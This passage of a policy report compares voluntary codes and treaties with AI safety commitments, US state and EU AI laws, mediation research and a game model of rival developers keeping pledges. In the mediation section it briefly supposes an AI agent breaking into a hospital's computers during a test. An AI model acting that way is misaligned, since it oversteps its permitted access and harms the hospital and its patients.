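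The two cases differ in more than enforcement. The OECD does not ask companies for a list of incidents, and might have received one if it had. The worst incidents happened in the summer of 2026, after the first OECD round and just before the EU's enforcement powers began. OpenAI and Anthropic had also publicly disclosed their main incidents before the AI Office sent any requests, so the law alone cannot explain those disclosures, though it probably explains some of the detail they gave afterwards. A company that wants to sell in Europe also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the Commission.

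The more than 30 companies without training summaries are a more useful comparison because they help separate the effect of a legal duty from the effect of enforcing it. Publishing a summary had been compulsory for a year, and anyone could see whether a company had done it. Some of these companies may have relied on the extra time the Act allows for models released before August 2025, but it seems likely that others ignored a binding rule because nobody could yet punish them. If many of them publish summaries in the months after the August letters, that would be fairly good evidence that enforcement changed their behaviour more than the legal duty alone had.

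Meta could provide another comparison, because it is subject to the AI Act but hasn't signed the code. If it reports incidents as fully as the signatories do, the law probably explains most of the reporting. If it reports less, the code may be increasing what signatories report, though the difference could also be because Meta was more hostile to the rules from the start.

None of this shows that models became safer. In an open letter to EU leaders, several non-profits, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained that the most demanding duties still rely on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. Until it can, the EU has a stronger right than the OECD to request information from providers, but only a limited ability to check it.

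### California, New York and Illinois

American states have made developers write and publish their own rules, whereas the EU has published a code that developers may use to comply. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (S.B. 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois approved S.B. 315 in 2026.

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York eventually adopted the same thresholds, and its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's threshold for the most advanced models is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the AI Office can also designate individual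 models below it.

CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above the American limit, from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen more between the two limits. Developers seldom disclose how much computing power they use, so the true numbers are probably higher, and outsiders cannot be sure who has to obey the law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
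|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Optional; the developer must disclose whether it used any | Optional; the developer must disclose whether it used any | Compulsory |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

The state laws define catastrophe narrowly, as an event with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts serious harm to a single person, to fundamental rights or to the environment.

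Penalties are low for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, outside evaluators who neglect their own duties can face penalties too. By comparison, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe the EU as much as

3% × $20 billion = $600 million.

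A $1 million fine would hardly influence such a company's decision to release a profitable model, but the publicity of a lawsuit by a state attorney general might.

The laws also leave out the most demanding Seoul promise. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying models that were too dangerous, but legislators removed the clause. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because the model was skilled at finding security flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations. CSIS notes that this was consistent with the Seoul commitments, but that no authority could have compelled it. California can punish a developer for breaking its own rule on dangerous releases, but does not require that rule to be strict.

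### Does voluntary practice prepare good law?

Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary commitments are a normal early stage of regulation. Individual companies try out a practice, then groups of them promise to adopt it, and it becomes what a competent company is expected to do. If some companies still lag behind, legislators then have some evidence that the practice is workable and can make it compulsory. Early airlines adopted safety practices this way before American regulators wrote them into rules. Wildeford thinks legislators who skip these stages risk designing a law badly, and gives the example of American environmental reviews, which now delay clean energy projects for years.

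He adds that a promise can matter in court before any legislation is passed. If a model helps someone attack a power station and the victims sue the developer for negligence, the judge will ask whether the developer took reasonable care, and judges often assess that by looking at what similar companies do. Once most developers test their models for hacking abilities, a developer that did not will have trouble defending itself.

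The state laws partly support him. AI companies introduced safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, jointly committed to them at Seoul in 2024, and were required to have them in California by 2026. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary texts and found four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. But CSIS does not conclude that the voluntary texts caused the laws. The same few companies, academics and campaigners worked on most of them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported a failed Californian bill and then led one of the groups that wrote the EU code. The computing threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order. So the laws and the promises may have common causes, and some of the laws would probably exist even without the Seoul promises.

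The provisions that became law also mostly matched what leading developers were already doing. Downs and colleagues would call them shallow, because they demand little change from the companies that shaped them. They may still make a difference to developers that had never published a framework, if the law covers those developers.

A related objection is that such laws entrench weak practices. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" after California settled on a mild version of S.B. 53. New York and Massachusetts moved quickly to the same model, and New York dropped mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protections. Congress could entrench this model further. A draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 uses the states' basic approach but would stop states from regulating AI development for three years.

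A weak first law does not always limit later ones. After California passed its mild law, Illinois approved a stricter one that kept the outside evaluations California and New York had dropped. Most of the texts also require developers to review their frameworks regularly, usually at least once a year, and provide for changes to the computing thresholds. But a yearly review helps only if somebody can object when the new version is worse.

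Enforcement may also discourage ambitious promises. Suppose one developer's framework promises outsiders a full month to test each model, while a rival's promises "appropriate" testing, and both give their testers three weeks. Only the first has broken California's law, although both did the same thing. The first developer then has a reason to use vaguer wording in next year's framework.

It is too early to say how often this happens. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, the month after California's law took effect. That timing is consistent with the worry, but the company gave competition as its reason, and xAI had already weakened its framework in August 2025, before the governor signed the law. Competitive pressure therefore explains the retreats at least as well as fear of penalties does.

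Legislators can reduce the problem by setting a minimum, so that companies can no longer rely on vague wording. A law could give outside testers at least three weeks with every model and let developers offer more. The EU code comes closer to this than the Californian law, because it has detailed measures that the companies did not write alone. A minimum would again risk fixing weak practice in place, unless regulators raised it as testing improved.

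Wildeford's own main doubt is about speed. Aviation had decades to turn habits into rules, and ordinary industries can learn from disasters. Pennsylvania, for example, passed its first dam safety law after a collapse in 1911 killed 78 people. AI developers might not get a second chance after a catastrophe. The process has been much quicker for AI, with about nineteen months between the Seoul summit and the start of California's law, but mainly for documents and reports. New York's legislators removed the rule that would matter most in a catastrophe, a ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous.

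## What the cases have in common and where they differ

These arrangements differ in their legal backing, how many parties they address, how precisely they describe the expected conduct, and who would find out about a breach. The compliance figures in the table measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the codes. The last column is a judgement about how well the evidence separates a code's effect from other causes.

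| Code | Parties addressed | Precision | Who monitors | Third-party help in disputes | Legal backing | Measured compliance | Evidence of a compliance effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN competition principles | All states and their companies | Fairly high, with many conditions | UNCTAD, mostly from public information | A go-between at most | National competition laws | No overall measure | Weak |
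| Fisheries code | All fishing states and companies | General, with precise supplements | States, anonymously; one outside study | None | Port controls on illegal fishing | None of 53 countries reached 70% | Weak |
| Health-worker code | 194 states, and recruiters | Moderate | States themselves | None | National rules in a few countries | 86 states had reported by September 2024 | Weak; surveys suggest little effect |
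| Baby-milk code | All states and manufacturers | High, except on free supplies | Campaigners, ATNI, UN agencies | Nestlé's commission; UNICEF in 1984 | Laws in 146 countries, mostly partial | Nestlé scored 21% in 2024 | Moderate for the code and boycott together |
| OECD Guidelines | Multinationals in or from 52 countries | Mostly general | NCPs, after a complaint | Mediation | Some due diligence laws | Little follow-up after cases close | Weak |
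| Hague Code | 145 states, most without missiles | Moderate on notices, vague on restraint | Other subscribers | None | None | Filing rates are secret | Moderate for notices, very weak for restraint |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Moderate; companies set their own thresholds | Companies and outside researchers | None | None at first; later some state laws | 12 of 20 published a framework | Fairly good for publication dates, weak for safety |
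| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Mostly low | Outside researchers | None | Possibly consumer law | 53% average score | Weak |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 companies | Low | Auditors that the companies choose | None | Possibly consumer law | Too early to measure | None yet |
| G7 code | Developers of advanced AI | General | Companies, in public reports | None | None | 24 organisations had reported by late 2025 | Weak |
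| EU code | Providers of general-purpose AI models | High | The EU's AI Office | None | AI Act, with fines | Incident reports, but incomplete | Moderate, mostly for the law |

### Patterns and exceptions

The best evidence concerns single acts that outsiders can see. Several AI companies published safety frameworks just before a deadline, and the United States agreed to send launch notices after years of refusing. The evidence is much weaker for continuing restraint, such as licensing fewer fishing boats, building fewer missiles or keeping a model's risk below a threshold. Such restraint usually requires a greater sacrifice, and outsiders have trouble observing it.

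People can object to a breach they can see, but the company also needs a reason to care about the objection. Labels on tins are easy to inspect, yet ATNI found fault with all 28 of the Nestlé labels it checked in Germany. It was also obvious that eight Seoul signatories' safety frameworks were missing.

In the more successful cases, the reason to comply came from outside the code. Nestlé faced a boycott, recruitment agencies could lose the NHS as a customer, and AI developers wanted to sell in Europe. The American launch notices are an exception, since nobody threatened the United States with a penalty. But sending a launch notice takes little effort and also benefits the sender. Outside pressure probably matters most when compliance is burdensome.

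Tam and colleagues used a similar idea to explain why the health-worker code had so little effect. They drew on Steven Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen's argument that health agreements with mainly social aims need incentives that suit the parties, institutions that promote compliance or penalise breaches, and well-funded groups that press for action. The campaign against Nestlé came closest to having all three. The Seoul commitments have attracted campaigners and researchers, but no institution promotes compliance or penalises breaches, and competition gives companies a strong incentive to relax their commitments.

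Having few parties has helped less than one might expect. Researchers can read every Seoul signatory's safety framework in a few days, which nobody could do for all the companies under the OECD Guidelines. Yet the 16 companies that made the 2023 White House commitments scored an average of only 53 percent.

High reporting rates are weak evidence of good conduct, even when reporting is compulsory. Almost all states report under the International Health Regulations, but according to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, experts routinely question whether their self-assessments are reliable, because states can manipulate them. External evaluations can correct this, but they are voluntary and few states use them. The article recommends combining self-reports with independent review.

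### Do treaties work better?

Eleven cases are too few to establish a pattern, and several involve the same AI companies. The larger studies mostly concern treaties. Hoffman, who also co-wrote the surveys on the health-worker code, led a ten-year review of research on whether treaties achieve their aims. He wrote for Democracy Without Borders that his team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that tried to measure a treaty's effects. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) statistically combined the results of 82 of those studies.

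Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. In these fields, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference, which is a bad sign for non-binding codes, because they seldom have any other mechanisms.

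Complaint procedures and transparency may still be useful despite this result. Governments may add complaint procedures to treaties on especially hard problems, such as torture, so a procedure could do some good and still appear mostly in treaties with poor results. Enforcement may look more effective than it is, because governments are more willing to accept sanctions when they already expect to comply.

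The definition of enforcement also matters. The review's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement alongside fines and legal penalties. Public criticism is often the only sanction under a code, but a treaty's text may not mention it or any other pressure that governments intend to use. Koremenos (2014) argues that an agreement without formal inducements to comply may still matter, because its designers may be relying on informal ones. A researcher who classified the baby-milk code by its text would record no enforcement, despite the boycott.

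Trade agreements may work better because the injured party can retaliate in kind, such as by matching a tariff increase. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with human rights, where a government gains nothing comparable from another's good behaviour. Some economists therefore suggest linking trade to other problems, so that countries that pollute lose access to markets. Laboratory experiments in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) found that such a link can help or hurt, depending on how much the parties gain from trade compared with the other goal.

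Two more of the review's findings are relevant to AI. Treaties from larger negotiations tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because each additional government wanted something weakened. Effects measured at signing were also larger than those measured after ratification. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations and the attention around them may influence governments more than the later legal steps do. The rush to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, followed by a long standstill, fits this explanation. But governments may also sign treaties when their conduct is already improving, which would produce the same result.

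### Experts' judgements of environmental agreements

A database of environmental agreements gives a more favourable picture. Breitmeier, Young and Zürn (2006), in *Analyzing International Environmental Regimes*, used it to compare "regimes", meaning sets of agreed rules on a subject together with the bodies that manage them. It covers 23 regimes, including those on whaling, ozone and the protection of the Rhine, which the team divided into 92 parts. Two experts separately assessed 80 of these parts and one expert assessed the other 12, so the database holds

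80 × 2 + 12 = 172 assessments.

A later analysis, *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011), reports the main result on compliance. In 52 of the 80 instances where states met or exceeded the requirements (65 percent), the experts thought the regime had a large influence on what states did. This figure estimates the regimes' effect on compliance, not just how often states complied, but it depends on each expert's view of what would have happened without the regime. An expert who has studied a regime for years may credit it too readily.

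Whether a rule was legally binding had almost no relationship with compliance (an average correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Binding rules were even associated with less progress on the underlying problem (−0.27), possibly because states avoid binding themselves to demanding rules. Deep or dense rules were associated with better compliance (0.40), which is some evidence against Downs and colleagues' expectation that deep agreements need more enforcement. Regimes that relied on help and persuasion did about as well as those that relied on enforcement.

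The two projects' findings on enforcement are hard to reconcile. Hoffman's team combined statistical studies from six fields, while the database contains expert opinion on one. The database can include details that large statistical studies miss, but the team's results are less likely to be skewed by experts' enthusiasm. The safest reading is probably that penalties help in some circumstances and that merely calling a rule binding does little.

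The nature of the problem may matter more than either. The 2011 article also describes a project, run from Oslo and Seattle, that covered 14 regimes. The chance of a significant improvement in behaviour was 95 percent when a capable organisation dealt with a well-understood problem on which interests did not badly conflict. It fell to 11 percent when a weak organisation faced a poorly understood problem with severe conflicts of interest. Catastrophic risk from AI looks much more like the second situation, because scientists disagree about the danger and a developer that takes fewer precautions may gain on its rivals.

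Both projects mainly cover treaty-based regimes, so they provide little evidence about a code that has no treaty or permanent organisation behind it. A non-binding recommendation from the ozone regime comes from a body whose members already meet regularly and send it data, while the Seoul signatories have no comparable body.

AI codes also address companies, which are easier to penalise than states. A hospital can buy its chatbot elsewhere and a regulator can demand documents, so enforcement need not be as weak as it is between governments. But a company can rewrite its promises faster than a state can leave a treaty. Given these differences, we cannot conclude that codes must do worse than treaties because treaties often fail, or that they will do just as well because binding status seems to matter so little.

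### Pledges and grades in the laboratory

An experiment can remove the selection effect by giving different rules to similar people. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) did this with 195 German students in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*. They had in mind the 2015 Paris climate agreement, under which governments set their own targets and then review each other's progress. AI companies that write their own safety frameworks and publish reports are in a similar position.

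The students played in groups of five. Each had 5 cheap chips worth €0.10 and 15 expensive ones worth €1, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip paid each of the five players €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily to zero at 100. The group did best if everyone contributed all their chips, although each player did best by keeping them.

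Players proposed a group target, pledged an amount, and then contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In some groups, players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"). They did this after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

Grading raised targets and pledges more clearly than contributions. In the most successful version, with grades at the end, contributions were only 19 percent higher than without grading, and a difference that large could fairly easily be chance (P = 0.112). If the difference was real, it mattered, because the average risk of the loss fell from 84 to 62 percent. Players also graded themselves more generously than others graded them, at 2.4 against 3.6 when the grades came last.

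One or two selfish players were usually enough to keep a group's contributions low. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first round as a "free rider". The six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer had an average of 1.66 free riders, while the eleven most successful groups had 0.09. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a player who gives little lowers the group's total. But other players also gave less after seeing how little the free riders gave. Some AI companies similarly reserve the right to take fewer precautions if a rival does.

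The experiment's participants were students playing once for a few euros, which limits how far its results apply to AI companies. The students could see exactly what everyone had contributed, which probably made review more effective than it would be among developers who keep secrets. But no customers, journalists or regulators read the grades, and the students would not meet the same group again. The experiment is therefore good evidence that peer review alone raises promises more readily than actual contributions, but it didn't test what review would achieve with outside pressure.

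### Reaching an agreement and keeping it

Mediation might add some of the commitment that review lacks, because people may feel more bound by terms they helped to write. The best-known evidence comes from small claims courts in Maine, which handled disputes over up to $800. *Small Claims Mediation in Maine* (McEwen and Maiman, 1981) compared three courts that offered mediation with three that did not. Defendants had paid in full in 70.6 percent of the cases settled by mediation, but in only 33.8 percent of those decided by a judge.

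In a longer follow-up, McEwen and Maiman (1984), in *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, reported that 80.7 percent of defendants complied fully after mediation, 44.5 percent after a judgment, and 48.3 percent when the parties had negotiated without a mediator. The difference between mediation and negotiation suggests that the mediator contributed something, which is especially relevant to codes that offer only consultation. But the comparison includes only 29 negotiated cases, and in another 38 percent of them the defendant had paid part of the debt.

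The courts did not assign cases at random, so people who were willing to pay might have chosen mediation. McEwen and Maiman checked this by asking the parties whether they had a choice. Defendants complied in 82 percent of settlements when the parties had chosen mediation and in 78 percent when the court had sent them there. If willingness to pay explained most of mediation's higher compliance rate, the gap between these two figures should have been larger.

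Neil Vidmar, who had studied a court in Ontario, argued instead that a defendant who admits owing part of the money is more likely both to compromise and to pay. McEwen and Maiman reanalysed some of his data and concluded that mediation mattered more. In *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes*, Vidmar analysed the data again and concluded the opposite. Wissler (1995) later studied four courts in the Boston area and agreed with McEwen and Maiman. *District Court, Small Claims Division Mediation in Michigan* (Donohue and Atkin, 2004) found a smaller gap, with full or partial payment in 79 percent of mediated cases and 56 percent of others.

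More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Mediating in Courts* (2025), a study of court records from 2019 to 2023 in Missoula County, Montana, found that many mediated agreements later failed and the cases went back to the judge. Tenants who had a lawyer or other representative were also less likely to settle with their landlords. Some unrepresented tenants may therefore have accepted terms that a lawyer would have told them to refuse.

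All these mediations took place in a courthouse. In Maine, a settlement became the court's judgment, and if talks failed, a judge decided the case, often the same day. A company in mediation at a National Contact Point usually risks much less if talks fail. The Maine results are therefore evidence only for mediation combined with a court.

Peace negotiations are closer to international codes because neither has a court behind it. *Agreement without peace?* (Beardsley, 2008) studied international crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that mediation helped the parties settle in the short run but could leave them with a less durable agreement than they would have reached alone. A mediator may, for example, promise aid to both sides if they sign. When the aid ends or the parties' demands change, the terms may no longer suit them. If mediators also tend to get the hardest crises, some of these agreements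 would have been fragile anyway.

The two bodies of research are compatible because a debtor in Maine usually had to do only one thing, while a government that has made peace must keep it for years. Nestlé's history looks more like the peace agreements, since a new boycott campaign began four years after the 1984 settlement.

Reaching an agreement and keeping it are separate achievements, and the rates multiply. In 2025 about 25 percent of mediations by National Contact Points led to agreement. Even if companies kept those agreements as often as the debtors in Maine did, only

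25% × 81% = 20%

of mediations would produce an agreement that lasted.

Changing conduct beyond the dispute is even harder. A debtor who pays one plumber may still cheat the next. According to the OECD, National Contact Points and the parties often seek changes in a company's policies at headquarters rather than at the site of the problem, which could help people who never complained. None of the mediation studies described here measured effects beyond the dispute, though these would be the most valuable ones for a safety code.

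### When rivals can restrain each other

Rivals may keep a promise without a court or a mediator if there are only a few of them and they expect to deal with one another for a long time. Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, pledge to let outsiders test every new model for a month before release. In each period, each earns 3 if both keep the pledge and 1 if both break it. A developer that breaks it alone earns 5, because it reaches customers first.

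If they meet only once, each does better by breaking the pledge. If they meet repeatedly, Birch can threaten to stop testing for good once it discovers that Alder has cheated. Alder then has to weigh a few periods at 5 against all the later ones at 1. Let *d* be the weight Alder gives to the next period compared with the present one, so that with *d* = 0.8 a payoff of 10 next period is worth 8 now. Let *k* be the number of periods for which Alder can cheat before Birch finds out and responds. The total values are

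keeping the pledge: 3 / (1 − d)

breaking it: [5 × (1 − dᵏ) + 1 × dᵏ] / (1 − d).

Keeping the pledge is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4dᵏ, which means

dᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

*d* must be at least 0.5 if Birch finds out after one period, and at least about 0.79 if it takes three, because 0.79³ is roughly 0.5. A company therefore has to be more patient to keep its word when detection is slower.

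A stronger penalty also helps. If a regulator's fines reduced the payoff from cheating from 5 to 4, the required value of dᵏ would fall to (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or a third. If detection took three periods, *d* would need to be only about 0.69.

The calculation assumes that the payoffs never change, that the game has no known last period, and that Birch always discovers a breach after *k* periods and never makes a false accusation. It also assumes that Birch will carry out its threat and that no third developer is outside the pledge. Even then, restraint is only one possible outcome, because both developers will cheat if each expects the other to.

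Several of these assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI. The weight *d* includes the chance that there will be a next period worth competing in. If Alder believes that each period carries a 30 percent chance of one company gaining a permanent lead, *d* cannot exceed 0.7. A weight of 0.7 is enough for restraint if Birch detects cheating after one period, but not if detection takes three. With more than two developers, the least patient one may start the collapse.

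The threat also harms the public, because Birch punishes Alder by abandoning its own safety tests, which leaves two untested models instead of one. A trade partner that retaliates with a tariff does much less damage to bystanders. Fines or lost contracts would be better punishments, since they hurt the company that cheated without making its rivals more dangerous.

### Seven weeks and 883 days

Epoch AI has found that models stay at the top of its index of AI capabilities for a median of about seven weeks. The average National Contact Point case took 883 days, and at that rate the lead could change about 18 times before a case ended.

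| Procedure or event | Time taken | Number of seven-week periods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to the European Commission, November 2026 | 18 days | 0.4 |
| Google's delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 days | 0.4 |
| Average consumer mediation in Belgium, 2025 | 57 days | 1.2 |
| Recommended length of a National Contact Point case | 12 to 14 months | 7 to 9 |
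| Average tax dispute between governments, 2024 | 27.4 months | 17 |
| Average National Contact Point case, 2025 | 883 days | 18 |

In the game above, if Birch waited for a ruling that took 18 periods, *d* would have to be at least 0.96. Rivals who can see the breach themselves don't have to wait for a ruling, but a disputed breach, like Google's alleged one, may leave them unsure whether to respond.

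Mediation can be faster than this. The Brussels Times' *Consumer requests to mediate disputes with businesses surge* (2026) reported that Belgium's consumer mediation service closed 4,783 cases in 2025 and settled about half amicably. But those disputes are presumably much simpler than one about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

The tax disputes show that a slow procedure can work. When two countries tax the same income, their officials can negotiate under a tax treaty. These talks take about as long as a National Contact Point case, but according to the OECD's *Tax certainty* (2025), 76 percent of the cases closed in 2024 were fully resolved and only 4 percent ended without agreement. Governments have hardly ever used the similar talks available under the UN competition principles. In a tax dispute, however, both sides usually want the treaty to keep working, and they can divide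 a sum of money. They can still divide it after two years of talks, but a dangerous model may have been in use for most of that time.

People keep using a model after its seven weeks in the lead, so a late finding can still be useful. A ruling that a company regularly gives testers too little time would also apply to its next model. Slow procedures are better suited to judging lasting practices than decisions about a particular release.

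### Which AI disputes suit mediation

Mediation works best when everyone with a large stake takes part and the parties can agree on specific terms. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers during a test. The hospital wants compensation, help with repairs and the agent's activity records, while the developer wants to avoid a lawsuit. A mediator could probably help them agree within weeks. Mediation might also suit a dispute over how a chatbot company handles users' complaints.

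In a dispute over whether a model is too dangerous to release, by contrast, the people at risk may be anywhere in the world, and most of them do not know about the dispute. A campaign group and a developer could agree on a slightly shorter delay and call the talks a success without making anyone safer. The parties also should not bargain over whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because that is a question of fact for a competent tester to answer.

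Anyone with a legitimate interest may complain under some codes, such as the OECD Guidelines, but an outsider would rarely have evidence of a breach. Employees and outside testers are more likely to know about a skipped test, though they may fear losing their jobs or their access. Rivals often have the technical knowledge to recognise a breach, but they gain from delaying a competitor's product. A workable procedure might accept complaints from all of these groups and require some evidence before asking the company to respond.

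A fast interim procedure could deal with the urgent part of a complaint and leave the rest for later. Suppose a tester complains that a developer has cut her access from four weeks to three days and plans to release the model on Friday. Within two days, a small panel of experts could ask the developer to preserve its records, limit the release for ten days and let the tester continue her work. The panel would not decide whether the developer had broken its commitments. The developer could refuse, but customers and regulators would learn of the refusal before the release rather than two years after it.

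The ten-day delay would take up a fifth of the seven weeks that a model typically spends in the lead, so companies would probably agree to such a procedure only if their main rivals did too. The panel would also make mistakes, because two days is too short to judge a technical complaint reliably. It could reduce the damage by asking only for steps that the developer can later reverse, such as delaying a release, and not for irreversible ones, such as publishing a model's weights.

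Even if the talks are confidential, a mediator who learns that someone is using a model to plan an attack should be free to warn the authorities. The parties should agree on this exception before the talks begin.

Faster procedures shorten only the time between a complaint and a response. If nobody outside a company knows it has skipped a test, a two-day panel is no more useful than an 883-day one. In the game, *k* is counted from the breach rather than the complaint, so inspectors or protected whistleblowers could reduce it more than a quicker mediator would.
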